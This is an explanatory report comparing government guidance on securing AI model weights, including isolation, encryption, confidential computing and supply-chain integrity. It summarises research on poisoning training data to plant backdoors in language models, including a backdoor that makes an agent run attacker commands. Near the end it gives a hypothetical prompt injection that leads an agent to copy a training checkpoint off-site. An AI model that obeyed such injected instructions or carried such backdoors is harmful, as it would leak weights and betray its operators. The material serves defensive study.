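NSA and its partners tell organisations to "aggressively isolate" the storage of weights. They suggest a protected storage vault, an HSM or a highly restricted zone, meaning a separate dedicated enclave. They do not say what a vault has to do, but for the zone they cite a detailed source, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Baseline Security Requirements for Network Security Zones* (2021).

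A zone, in the Canadian document, is a network environment with a well-defined perimeter and known connection points. All traffic between two zones has to pass through a controlled interface, and a named authority is accountable for each zone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sets these conditions for a highly restricted zone:

- Only other zones that the organisation controls can connect to it. Systems on the public internet have no access.
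- Every device on its network has to prove its identity, or the organisation has to establish it through physical security and strict control of how devices are set up.
- Insiders face stricter controls than in an ordinary restricted zone.
- Encryption or a similar service protects traffic inside the zone from eavesdropping.

The contractor can set the zone's interface to refuse every connection except the few that the model needs.

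The ban on public access limits where an organisation can run the model. The contractor can keep both the stored weights and the servers that run the model in the highly restricted zone, because all its users are inside the company. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to put its servers in a less protected zone, where they would load a readable copy of the weights each time they started. Both companies could say that they had isolated their weight storage, even though the second would also have readable weights outside the highly restricted zone.

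The Canadian document is also limited to unclassified systems and two lower levels of protected information, which matters to some of NSA's intended readers. Systems that hold highly sensitive or classified information need further design work, and the Canadian agency asks organisations to contact it about this. A contractor running a model for a classified programme could not rely on this type of zone alone.

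### Supporting controls

Most of the other controls apply to the whole AI system, and several also protect weights. NSA and its partners call for multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. An attacker can use a fake website to collect an ordinary login code and immediately enter it on the real one. A phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key that follows the FIDO standard, ties its response to the address of the genuine site, so a response captured on a fake site is useless. This makes it much harder to steal the two accounts needed to defeat a two-person rule.

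Administrators should also work from privileged access workstations, which are computers used only for administration. They have no email or general web browsing, which are common sources of infection. The agencies recommend limiting access by role, or preferably by attributes "where feasible". A role-based system might let all 12 of the contractor's engineers reach the weights because they are engineers. An attribute-based system can also check whether the engineer works on this model, is using an approved workstation and has a current approval. This is more precise, but the contractor has to keep that information up to date.

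The agencies suggest finding insiders with user and entity behavior analytics, software that learns what is normal for each person and machine and flags departures from it. For example, it might flag an engineer who usually reads log files but starts copying large files late at night. The suggestion appears only in the document's closing list of important measures, along with regular checks for signs of compromise on every device used for privileged access. The agencies do not explain how to set up either measure. Behavior analytics would also be less effective against an engineer whose normal work is moving weights between servers.

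NSA and its partners recommend hiring outside experts to audit AI systems and try to break into them before deployment. For the contractor, a useful test would give the experts an ordinary employee's account and ask them to obtain the weights. This would test the zone, the approval system and the HSM together, including any gaps between them.

The last two controls cover copies of the model. The agencies advise making hashes and encrypted copies of each model release and archiving them in a tamper-proof location. The hashes, the keys or both should go in a separate vault or HSM, so that no one can get the encrypted model and its key from the same place. The agencies also call for automatic and irretrievable deletion of components, such as models and keys, at the end of any process that exposes them. Overwriting a terabyte on every disk that has held it takes time, and backups are easy to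 miss. If every stored copy is encrypted, the contractor can instead destroy the key, which makes all the copies unreadable. The contractor should use separate keys for the archived releases so that they remain readable.

### The Performance Goals codes

Many of the document's instructions end with a code such as "CPG 2.E". Each code refers to a related goal in CISA's Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a voluntary set of minimum practices. The goal is often much weaker than the instruction beside it.

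For the two-person rules, NSA and its partners cite goal 2.E of CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*. In the version they refer to, 2.E calls for administrators to use separate accounts for administration and for everyday work such as email, but it does not require a second person. For the advice on HSM keys and isolated storage, they cite 2.L, which calls for organisations not to store sensitive data in readable form and to limit access to authorised users. It does not mention HSMs or separate network zones. The contractor could meet both goals and still let one administrator copy the weights.

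The codes are also out of date. CISA first issued the goals in October 2022 and had already renumbered them once, in March 2023, according to CISA (2023). It released version 2.0 on 10 December 2025, as it announced in *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), and changed most of the numbers again. The new version, CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), includes a conversion table. The codes most relevant to weights have changed as follows:

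| Advice in the 2024 document | Code given there | Code in version 2.0 | What the old code means in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person access to weights | 2.E | 3.G | Documenting the layout of the network |
| Boundary protection and firewalls | 2.F | 3.I | Not in use |
| Phishing-resistant login and privileged access workstations | 2.H | 3.F | Not in use |
| Encryption in transit | 2.K | 3.K | Not in use |
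| Encryption at rest and isolated storage | 2.L | 3.K | Not in use |
| Log collection | 2.T | 3.Q | Not in use |
| Detection of incidents and abnormal activity | 3.A | Removed, with its content moved to 4.B | Changing default passwords |

Some of the new goals are closer to the advice on weights. Goal 3.G now includes separation of duties, or dividing responsibilities among several people to reduce the risk of fraud and error. This could stop the engineer who manages the encryption keys from also managing the storage, although the person in each role would still work alone. Goal 3.K lists encryption, digital signatures and hashes as ways to protect the confidentiality and integrity of network communications, which is more accurate than the 2024 advice on safetensors. A new goal, 3.H, is to grant only the minimum necessary privileges and review permissions every quarter.

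CISA describes the goals as a minimum level of security. Zero trust is an approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network. CISA does not yet consider it a suitable goal, because many small organisations would find it hard to implement. NSA and its partners recommend zero trust for AI deployments, so their document goes beyond the goals it cites. CISA plans to update the goals every 24 to 36 months, and their numbers may change again.

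### From storage to accelerator memory

The contractor's weights go through several states between arriving and producing answers, and the strongest controls cover only some of them.

| Stage | State of the weights | Controls in the document |
|---|---|---|
| The file arrives from the developer | Encrypted on the network, then readable | Encryption in transit, signature and hash checks, inspection in a secure development zone |
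| The contractor stores the file | Encrypted | HSM keys, isolated storage, two-person access, hardware protections |
| The server requests the data key | Encrypted, but with the key in server memory | Access controls and logs |
| The server decrypts the file | Readable in server memory | Hardened containers or virtual machines, security updates, restricted administrator access |
| The server loads the accelerators | Readable on the internal connection and in accelerator memory | The same general controls |
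| Analysts query the model | Readable in accelerator memory | API login, minimal output, monitoring |
| The contractor retires the model | Leftover copies on disks and in backups | Secure deletion |

Encryption at rest stops helping once the server decrypts the file. The weights are then readable in the server's memory and on its internal connections, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The contractor then relies on updates, strict logins and limits on who can administer the servers to keep out intruders and dishonest administrators. The agencies also recommend firewall allow lists, which can block outgoing connections to unknown addresses, but the guidance sets no limit on how much data may leave.

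The main protection at this stage is confidential computing, which means processing data in hardware-protected areas. NSA and its partners do not mention it. The server's processor and accelerator each have such an area and encrypt the data passing between them. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of its state, a process called attestation. The contractor could set its key service to release the data key only to a server that provides this evidence, so a server without the protection could not decrypt the weights.

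Researchers disagree about how much of this protection extends to the accelerator's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chip protects data on the way from the server but does not encrypt its memory. It described the newer B100, from the Blackwell generation, as adding memory encryption, though the chip was not yet available to test in a confidential configuration. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* likewise describes weights as encrypted in accelerator memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), however, weights are stored in readable form in the memory of both generations, and the hardware only controls which software may read them. The paper's explanation is that the chip needs the weights every time it processes an input, and encrypting all of that traffic would slow it down too much.

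The disagreement matters to the contractor mainly if an attacker can physically tamper with the accelerator. On either account, the hardware should stop an administrator or intruder from reading the weights through the server's operating system. The contractor should ask the manufacturer what its exact chip model encrypts, and keep the machines in a locked, monitored room whatever the answer.

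## The 2025 data guidance and the 2026 supply-chain guidance: checking integrity

*AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), released on 22 May 2025, never uses the word "weights". It mentions "model parameters" only three times, each time as something that training changes or an attacker might tamper with. In March 2026, Australia and seven other countries issued guidance on the AI supply chain. That guidance mentions weights, chiefly as a place where attackers can hide malware. Both documents help organisations check that nobody has altered their data or models, but neither has a section on preventing model theft.

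### Reading weights as data

Two of the three mentions of model parameters are about data. NSA and its partners advise organisations to use digital signatures to verify the datasets for training, fine-tuning and other "post-training processes that affect model parameters", and to clean the data before any process that adjusts the parameters. Only the third mention is about protecting the parameters themselves. It is advice to secure training pipelines so that malicious actors cannot tamper with "datasets or model parameters".

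An organisation could still apply the whole document to its weights by treating them as data, and the text gives some support for this. The agencies set out to protect the data used to develop, test and operate an AI system, and no model can operate without its weights. They also use the US intelligence community's definition of data security, which covers unauthorised access and use as well as modification. In the 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners had already listed weights among the "sensitive AI information" to encrypt.

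On the other hand, the phrase "datasets or model parameters" suggests that the two are different things. The agencies' examples are images, captions, encyclopedia articles and metadata, so they probably did not have weights in mind. An organisation could still apply the ten recommended practices to a weights file. The table shows what protection against theft this would give.

| Practice | What it involves | Effect on theft of weights |
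|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Authoritative sources and a signed, append-only record of changes | None |
| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Checksums and hashes | None |
| 3. Digital signatures | Quantum-resistant signatures on the original and each revision | None |
| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Zero trust, with secure enclaves for processing | Protects weights while the model runs |
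| 5. Classification and access control | Labels for sensitivity, with controls to match | Limits who can read the file |
| 6. Encryption | AES-256 in storage, in transit and during processing | Makes a copy useless without the key |
| 7. Secure storage | Devices that comply with the FIPS 140-3 standard | Protects against theft of the device |
| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Data masking, differential privacy, federated learning | Mostly none, and federated learning can add copies |
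| 9. Secure deletion | Erasing drives before reuse or disposal | Protects discarded drives |
| 10. Risk assessments | Repeated reviews using standard frameworks | Indirect, if the review covers weights |

**Encryption.** The agencies consider AES-256 resistant to quantum computers. For data in transit they suggest TLS "with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption", but AES-256 alone may not be enough. Before TLS uses AES, the two computers agree on a key by another method, and a future quantum computer could break the methods most commonly used for this. Someone who recorded a transfer of weights today could then recover the key and decrypt the recording. An organisation that needs its weights to stay secret for many years should therefore use post-quantum key agreement as well as AES-256.

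FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. For storage devices, NSA and its partners single out Level 3, the second highest of four levels, which includes protection against physical tampering. This helps if someone steals the device, but not if an intruder has a valid account, because the device decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it.

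The 2025 guidance advises protecting data during processing. This goes beyond the 2024 guidance, which called for encryption at rest and in transit but did not explicitly call for it while the model runs. The 2024 guidance also used "enclave" to mean a separate part of the network, whereas the 2025 guidance appears to use it to mean a protected area for computation. An enclave of this second kind could protect weights in memory, where they would otherwise be readable, though such enclaves have weaknesses of their own. The agencies do not say which hardware to use or how to check that it is working.

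A large quantum computer could work out the private keys behind many current signatures, which would let a forger sign an altered model. The agencies recommend two newer signature standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, to prevent this. These standards don't prevent theft of the weights, because a thief doesn't need to forge a signature.

**Classification.** NSA and its partners advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. An organisation could sensibly extend this rule to training, so that a model trained on secret records would also be classified as secret, since weights can reveal some of the training data. But the rule would fail for a frontier developer, whose model may have been trained mostly on public web pages and would get a low classification despite its value. The developer would have to classify the weights by their value to a thief.

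Secure erasure stops someone from recovering weights from a discarded drive, but not from copying them while the drive is in use. Most of the privacy techniques protect the people described in the training data. Federated learning, in which several organisations train a model without pooling their data, normally requires each organisation to hold a copy of the current parameters, so there are more places from which someone could steal the weights.

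An organisation that applied all ten practices to its weights would still lack the strictest controls from 2024, because the 2025 document does not call for two-person access or for isolating the weights in their own part of the network.

### Poisoned data and data drift

The rest of *AI Data Security* deals with three risks. The first is the data supply chain, meaning inaccurate or malicious material that arrives with third-party data or that someone inserts after the organisation receives the data. The second is maliciously modified data, under which the agencies also include some accidental problems, such as duplicates and missing metadata. The third is data drift, when the data a system receives gradually stop resembling the data it learned from, for example because a supplier has switched from miles to kilometres.

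Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. It matters for weights because the result is a flawed model, even if no one touches the weights file. The agencies take their figures from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, who described two ways of doing it:

- **Split-view poisoning:** many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. NSA and its partners put the cost of controlling enough of a dataset at roughly $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60.
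- **Frontrunning poisoning:** Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and attackers can predict when it will copy each page. If they edit a page just before that, the snapshot keeps the edit even when a moderator reverses it minutes later. The agencies say attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

These figures describe 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues used domain prices from July 2023 and found that $60 a year would buy at least 0.01% of each dataset they priced. They found no evidence of split-view poisoning in the two datasets they checked for it. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted the integrity checks they recommended, which rely on a hash for each image, but three datasets published after the paper first appeared still had no such hashes.

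NSA and its partners recommend the same hash checks for image lists. For snapshots, they suggest that collectors randomise the order or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. Neither measure works for pages gathered by a general web crawler, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check it properly.

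### Later experiments on poisoning

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case the trigger made the model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the share of poisoned text was tiny:

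420,000 poisoned tokens ÷ 260,000,000,000 training tokens ≈ 0.00016%

A token is a word or part of a word.

This result weakens the case for one of the agencies' suggestions, adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples. The largest models in the experiment saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked equally well in both. Training on clean data after the poisoning was more useful. It slowly weakened a different backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which switched the model's output from English to German.

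Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put the Wikipedia figure in proportion. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training corpus, so 6.5% of it would be about 0.004% of the total. That is still hundreds of thousands of articles, far more than 250. They also examined a wider route, public comments on web pages, by multiplying three estimates:

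3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those survive filtering ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they simulated the comments rather than posting them on live sites.

The two most recent experiments differ on whether planted behaviour is stronger or weaker in larger models after further training. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival. After ordinary instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage of training to plant a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands.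 All later training was clean. With the more effective of their two triggers, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model and on 93% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters.

One possible explanation is that the bias towards a company could appear in any answer on the subject, so ordinary training had a chance to correct it, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Hu and colleagues found that after the first stage the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general tests. All of these models are small compared with the leading ones, so the results are only a rough guide to how larger models would behave.

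NSA and its partners say that slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift, and that abrupt, dramatic changes probably mean someone is trying to compromise the model. Someone following this advice could miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model may show neither kind of change.

The agencies suggest that organisations using someone else's model ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could sign this in good faith even if the data contained poisoned documents it didn't know about.

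### The March 2026 guidance on models

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published its supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sealed the update. The NSA was the only American agency to do so; CISA and the FBI did not. NCSC-NZ published New Zealand's edition as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

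The agencies describe three main ways a downloaded model can be dangerous. An attacker can put malicious code in the file, a danger that the 2023 guidelines also cover. An attacker can also alter the model itself to make it perform worse or give it a backdoor. Or an attacker can hide pieces of malware in the weights, where antivirus software may not look. Changing the last bit of a weight usually has little effect on the model, so a model with one billion weights can hold one billion hidden bits, or 125 megabytes. Something else, such as a script supplied with the model, then has to reassemble the malware and run it.

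The agencies first recommend file formats that hold only weights and cannot run code, which they say rarely have significant downsides. However, *DITTO* (2026) found that the unsafe pickle format remained prevalent among 10,023 popular repositories created over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face scans these files, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that its lists of dangerous patterns are incomplete and that people have already found malicious models on the site. The scanner also wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 harmless models that *DITTO* tested (25.1%), and staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

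The other main remedies are hashes or signatures, and performance tests before and during use. The table shows what each remedy could do for a water company that downloads an open model to help its engineers.

| Problem with the model | Weights-only format | Hash or signature check | Performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher put malicious code in the file | Prevents it | Misses it | Probably misses it |
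| Someone altered the weights after publication | No effect | Detects it | May detect it |
| The model learned a backdoor from poisoned data | No effect | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| The publisher hid malware in the weights | Removes one way to run it | Misses it | Probably misses it |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that a hash can confirm that a file matches its source, but not that the source was sound. They therefore recommend using trusted suppliers, but warn that this does not remove all risk. They also recommend pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which can disrupt hidden malware but often makes the model perform worse. These changes alter the weights, so the water company would have to compute a new hash for its own version. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, since the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived several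 stages of clean training.

Another suggestion is a reproducible build, in which the developer releases a model's components and instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums. For a large language model, this would mean repeating months of training in a data centre, so the method is realistic only for small models.

### Questions for vendors, and the missing one

The agencies want their advice to shape what organisations ask of suppliers, and they attach a "key question" to nearly every risk. Three of these questions cover how to check that a saved model is not compromised, that no one has maliciously modified it, and that it is not hiding malware. The agencies also advise organisations to check a vendor's security practices and track record, and to require an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, including the sources of its training data. NCSC-NZ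 and its partners suggest contract terms such as audit rights, limits on using the customer's data for training, and a clear division of responsibilities.

None of the questions is about how the vendor stops people from stealing its weights. The agencies name confidentiality as something an attacker could compromise, but their examples of harm are exposed training data, a system that works less well and malicious code. They tell organisations to consider who has access to their "model inventory", without saying what to do about it. They use "extraction attacks" twice, first for the extraction of training data and then, in a sentence about testing tools, possibly in the same sense. The closest they come to advice on theft is a link to the 2024 deployment guidance in the further reading.

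A customer can still ask the missing question. The audit rights would let it check the answer if the contract covers the systems where the vendor keeps its weights.

### What changed from the October version

The list of changes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) includes four new sections, on assessing supply-chain integrity, revising risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing model performance. The guidance now also advises organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to check each new version before using it. This addition matters for weights, but it is not on the list. With a registry, the water company could tell whether the file on its server is the one it approved.

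The update is also vaguer about the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cited surveys in which about 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems and about 25% had been victims of data poisoning. The March version replaces the first figure with "the majority" and the other two with "several".

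Both versions say that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that malicious actors are already poisoning training data. This appears to refer to *AI Data Security*, in which NSA and its partners call poisoning a viable threat but report no actual cases.

### Who needs integrity and who needs confidentiality

When the water company uses a model with published weights, it needs to know that its copy is the one the developer released and that the model has no hidden behavior, because a backdoored agent with access to the company's systems could do serious damage. There is no point in keeping the weights secret, since they are already public. The 2025 and 2026 documents suit this type of reader well.

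A developer with unreleased weights, by contrast, is mainly concerned that someone will copy them. It trained the model, so it already knows where the file came from. It still needs integrity checks, because an insider who altered the weights could affect every customer. Those checks don't prevent copying, so it also needs the 2024 controls.

An organisation can also move from one position to the other. If the water company fine-tunes the open model on its maintenance records and maps of its pumping stations, it creates new weights that no one else has and that may reveal some of that information. It then has to keep the new weights confidential, even though anyone can download the originals.

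## Whom the documents address and why they say weights matter

The agencies name the intended readers of each of the three joint documents, which helps an organisation that has to keep its weights confidential work out which one applies to it.

| | 2023 guidelines | 2024 deployment guidance | 2025 data guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 23 agencies and ministries from 18 countries | 7 agencies from all five partners | 6 agencies from four partners, without Canada |
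| Intended readers | Providers of any machine learning system | Organisations that run someone else's system on their own premises or in a private cloud | Organisations that use AI in daily work, including defence companies, federal agencies and critical infrastructure |
| Exclusions | AI that does not use machine learning, such as rule-based systems | Organisations that only use a system someone else has deployed | None stated |
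| Duties of developers | Build in security controls, make the most secure option the default, and tell users about remaining risks | Give the deploying organisation a threat model | Filter training data and certify that it contains no known compromised data |
| Stated reason to protect models | The investment they represent, and the help they could give an attacker | The cost of the computing power, data and algorithms behind them, and the misuse of deployed systems | Anyone who manipulates the data can manipulate the model's decisions |

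### Providers, deployers and users

The 2023 guidelines define a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that buys access to another company's model and offers customers a chatbot under the bank's name is therefore a provider, even though it never holds the weights. When CISA (2023) presented the guidelines, it said they apply to all types of AI systems, "not just frontier models".

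Under this definition, a start-up that has released nothing might not count as a provider, because a model still in training is neither on the market nor in service. This makes little practical difference, because the NCSC and its partners urge all developers to read the guidelines.

The 2024 document has a narrower audience. NSA and its partners call it "most applicable" to organisations that run externally developed systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". That includes a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers, but not the bank, which has no weights to protect. The agencies neither exclude a company that runs a licensed model on rented public cloud servers nor name it among the main readers.

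The agencies wrote the 2025 document mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. In its announcement, NSA singled out system owners and administrators in the Department of Defense, national security systems and defence companies, including those still planning to adopt AI.

Most of what the agencies ask of developers is meant to benefit customers. In 2023 they said that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, because users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the component's risks. In 2024 they told deployers to require a threat model from the system's primary developer. In 2025 they asked developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, to make every effort to filter malicious and inaccurate material out of their training data. NSA and its partners admit that they cannot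 yet prescribe precise methods for this, but say that developers would ideally describe their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. A developer could meet all these requests and still protect its own copy of the weights poorly.

### The developer's own copy

None of the three documents gives developers detailed controls for their own unreleased weights. If a frontier developer has just finished training a model and will spend six months testing it before release, the 2023 guidelines give it only general advice on keeping the weights confidential, and the 2025 document helps only with the training data. The agencies wrote the stricter 2024 controls for deployers, and they refer readers back to the 2023 guidelines for design and development.

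If every organisation follows only the advice meant for it, a defence contractor that licenses a model could guard its copy more strictly than the developer guards the original. A thief would then do better to attack the developer, which also has the checkpoints, the training code and any newer models.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the real risk to American interests is the theft of unreleased "internal" models, although public models get most of the attention. This concern is reasonable because a competitor can query a released model to study it and train another model on the answers, but can't query an unreleased one. Stealing the weights may be the only way to get its capabilities before release.

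Developers can argue that they are free to adopt the 2024 controls. The agencies exclude only organisations that do not deploy a system themselves, and a developer that serves its own model to customers deploys one. Sotiropoulos's guide to the UK code applies the 2024 advice on enclaves to such a company. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies also ask for access controls in both research and deployment environments.

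This reply works well for finished models. A developer can encrypt the file, keep the keys in an HSM and require two people to open the archive, just as a contractor can. It is harder to apply the same controls during training. A training run that saves a checkpoint every two hours for 90 days produces:

12 checkpoints per day × 90 days = 1,080 checkpoints

Each checkpoint saved during training contains a full set of weights. The developer can delete most checkpoints, but researchers may need to open several a day to see how training is going, and a second person would have to approve and watch each session. The developer also cannot confine the weights to a small storage zone while thousands of accelerators are updating them, so it would have to extend the restricted zone to the whole training cluster, including the staff and software that keep it running. The 2024 document has no advice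 on either problem, probably because its intended readers do not train frontier models.

The reply is therefore right about scope, but developers must still work out the most difficult controls by themselves, and they are under less pressure to do so. All the guidance is voluntary, but a customer can ask a contractor why it ignored advice written for organisations like it. If a customer asks a developer why it ignored the strict advice, the developer can answer that the advice was meant for other organisations.

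### The reasons the agencies give

NSA and its partners give their fullest explanation of why weights matter in the conclusion of the 2024 document. They write that weights "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites" for training an advanced model. These prerequisites are computing power, improvements to the algorithms, and training data, which had to be collected and processed and may be sensitive. Someone who steals the weights gets the benefit of this work without paying for it. The agencies also call weights "the essence of the AI system" in their closing list of measures.

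The agencies' other reason is misuse. They warn that attackers who have historically stolen sensitive information and intellectual property may now try to "co-opt deployed AI systems" for malicious ends. This seems to mean hijacking a system while it runs on the victim's machines, for example by taking over a company's AI assistant to search its files. A thief can also misuse a stolen copy elsewhere. The agencies come close to saying this when they call for measures against both data theft and the misuse of AI systems, and immediately give weights as an example of what to protect. However, they do not say what a thief might do with the model.

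In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC and its partners expect some threats to grow because AI "enables new, automated attack vectors", referring to attackers who already have AI tools. They come closest to discussing dangerous models in their list of assets, which includes assessments with "information about potentially unsafe capabilities and failure modes". A provider should therefore protect a report showing that its model can do something dangerous, but the agencies do not give the capability itself as a reason to protect the model.

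In none of the three documents do they argue that a model's hacking ability makes its weights dangerous to lose. This matters because the reason for protecting weights affects how much protection is worth paying for. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million in competitive advantage if someone stole its model, and that better controls would reduce the chance of theft from 3% to 1% a year. Counting only its own loss, the developer would gain:

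2% × $500 million = $10 million a year

Now suppose the thief could also use the model to break into hospitals, banks and power companies, causing $5 billion of damage. The controls would then be worth:

2% × ($500 million + $5,000 million) = $110 million a year

If the controls cost $50 million a year, the developer would reject them based on the first calculation, even though they would be worth the money based on the second. The second calculation includes damage to other people, which the developer may never have to pay for.

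The two reasons can also lead to different decisions about old models. A model loses commercial value when its maker releases a better one, and the maker may then protect the old one less. The old model's hacking ability could remain useful for longer, particularly against organisations that are slow to install security updates.

The 2023 guidelines already ask providers to assess the effects on "wider society" if someone compromises an AI component, so a careful developer would include a stolen model's hacking ability in its threat model without waiting for new guidance. The agencies may have avoided arguing that hacking ability makes weights dangerous to lose because the same reasoning would apply to publishing them. The agencies would then have had to address whether companies should release open models.

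### The June 2026 statement

Six agency heads from the Five Eyes countries, including two Americans (the acting director of CISA and the head of cyber security at NSA), signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* on 22 June 2026. They expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and cyber defence, and they write that the timeline "is not years, it is months".

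The statement lists five practical actions for organisations: expose fewer systems to attack, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, strengthen access controls, and prepare for incidents. The agency heads also recommend using AI for defence, for example to find vulnerabilities earlier. They do not mention weights or model theft.

Their warning nevertheless adds a reason to protect weights that the earlier documents lack. If frontier models can transform cyber attack, anyone who steals a model's weights gets that capability without the developer's monitoring or refusals. If attackers can also exploit new vulnerabilities sooner, a developer that takes a month to update the servers holding its weights runs a greater risk than it did in 2023.

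There are fair reasons for leaving weights out. The agency heads were writing to the leaders of all kinds of organisations, most of which have no valuable weights. Attackers can also get help from open models or from accounts on commercial services, so preventing theft would not remove the threat. But the statement ends with an appeal to leaders across industry, "including vendors", and a request that frontier developers protect their models would have fitted there.

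### The guide to agentic AI

The agencies had published a longer document two months earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. It covers AI agents, systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and web search. All five countries took part, although the FBI did not.

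In this guide, the agencies label each group of practices with the readers who need it most: developers for design, developers and vendors for development, and vendors and operators for deployment and operation. The same arrangement would suit a guide to protecting weights, since a developer, a cloud provider and a customer may each hold a copy and need different controls.

The guide does not mention model weights, but its further reading links to all three earlier documents, including the 2024 controls. Several of its recommendations would help protect weights, because an agent with access to weights is in much the same position as an employee with access.

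Suppose a frontier developer uses an agent to manage its training jobs, and the agent can read checkpoints and open outside connections. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, telling it to copy a checkpoint to another server. This is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several measures that would make the attack harder:

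- Give the agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. An agent that schedules jobs may not need to read the weights at all.
- Require a person to approve actions where a mistake would be costly. The agencies list network egress, meaning data leaving the network, among their examples.
- Keep agents in enclaves from which they cannot alter the logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot hide what it did.
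- Use data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive data leaving the organisation, and tune them to the way agents behave.

The guide also helps answer whether an agent could be the second person under the two-person rule. The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but also want a human's approval when the stakes are high. Copying a frontier model's weights is a high-stakes action, so approval by agents alone would not be enough. Even adding one human approver would fall short of two-person control, which requires two people.

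The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A developer that followed this literally would give agents no access to its weights.

### American measures against the theft of models

The United States has adopted or proposed three measures that deal more directly with the theft of advanced AI. They apply only to the United States, while the joint documents carry the names of several countries.

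| Measure | Status | What it calls for | Does it name weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Signed in June 2026 | Partnerships with willing companies within 120 days | No |
| H.R. 3919 | Bill, not enacted | An NSA "AI Security Playbook", with a final report within 270 days of enactment | Yes |
| Section 6601 of the 2026 defence authorisation act | Law since December 2025 | NSA guidance on theft by nation states, with no deadline | No |

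President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to partner with companies to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". The NSA Director has to act through the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which led the 2024 guidance. The 120-day deadline fell in October 2026.

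The government can offer its partners threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. It can also support security research that companies cannot do alone. This help goes well beyond guidance, since a developer cannot run intelligence-grade background checks or see classified reports about who is trying to steal its models. But only "willing" companies take part, and the memorandum does not specify any controls they must adopt in return.

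Section 4(c) names only one threat, "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so the attacker needs the model's answers but not its weights. Vetting staff and securing data centres would do little against distillation but would help prevent the theft of weights, so the section appears to cover that as well. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* described the memorandum as protecting frontier models from theft.

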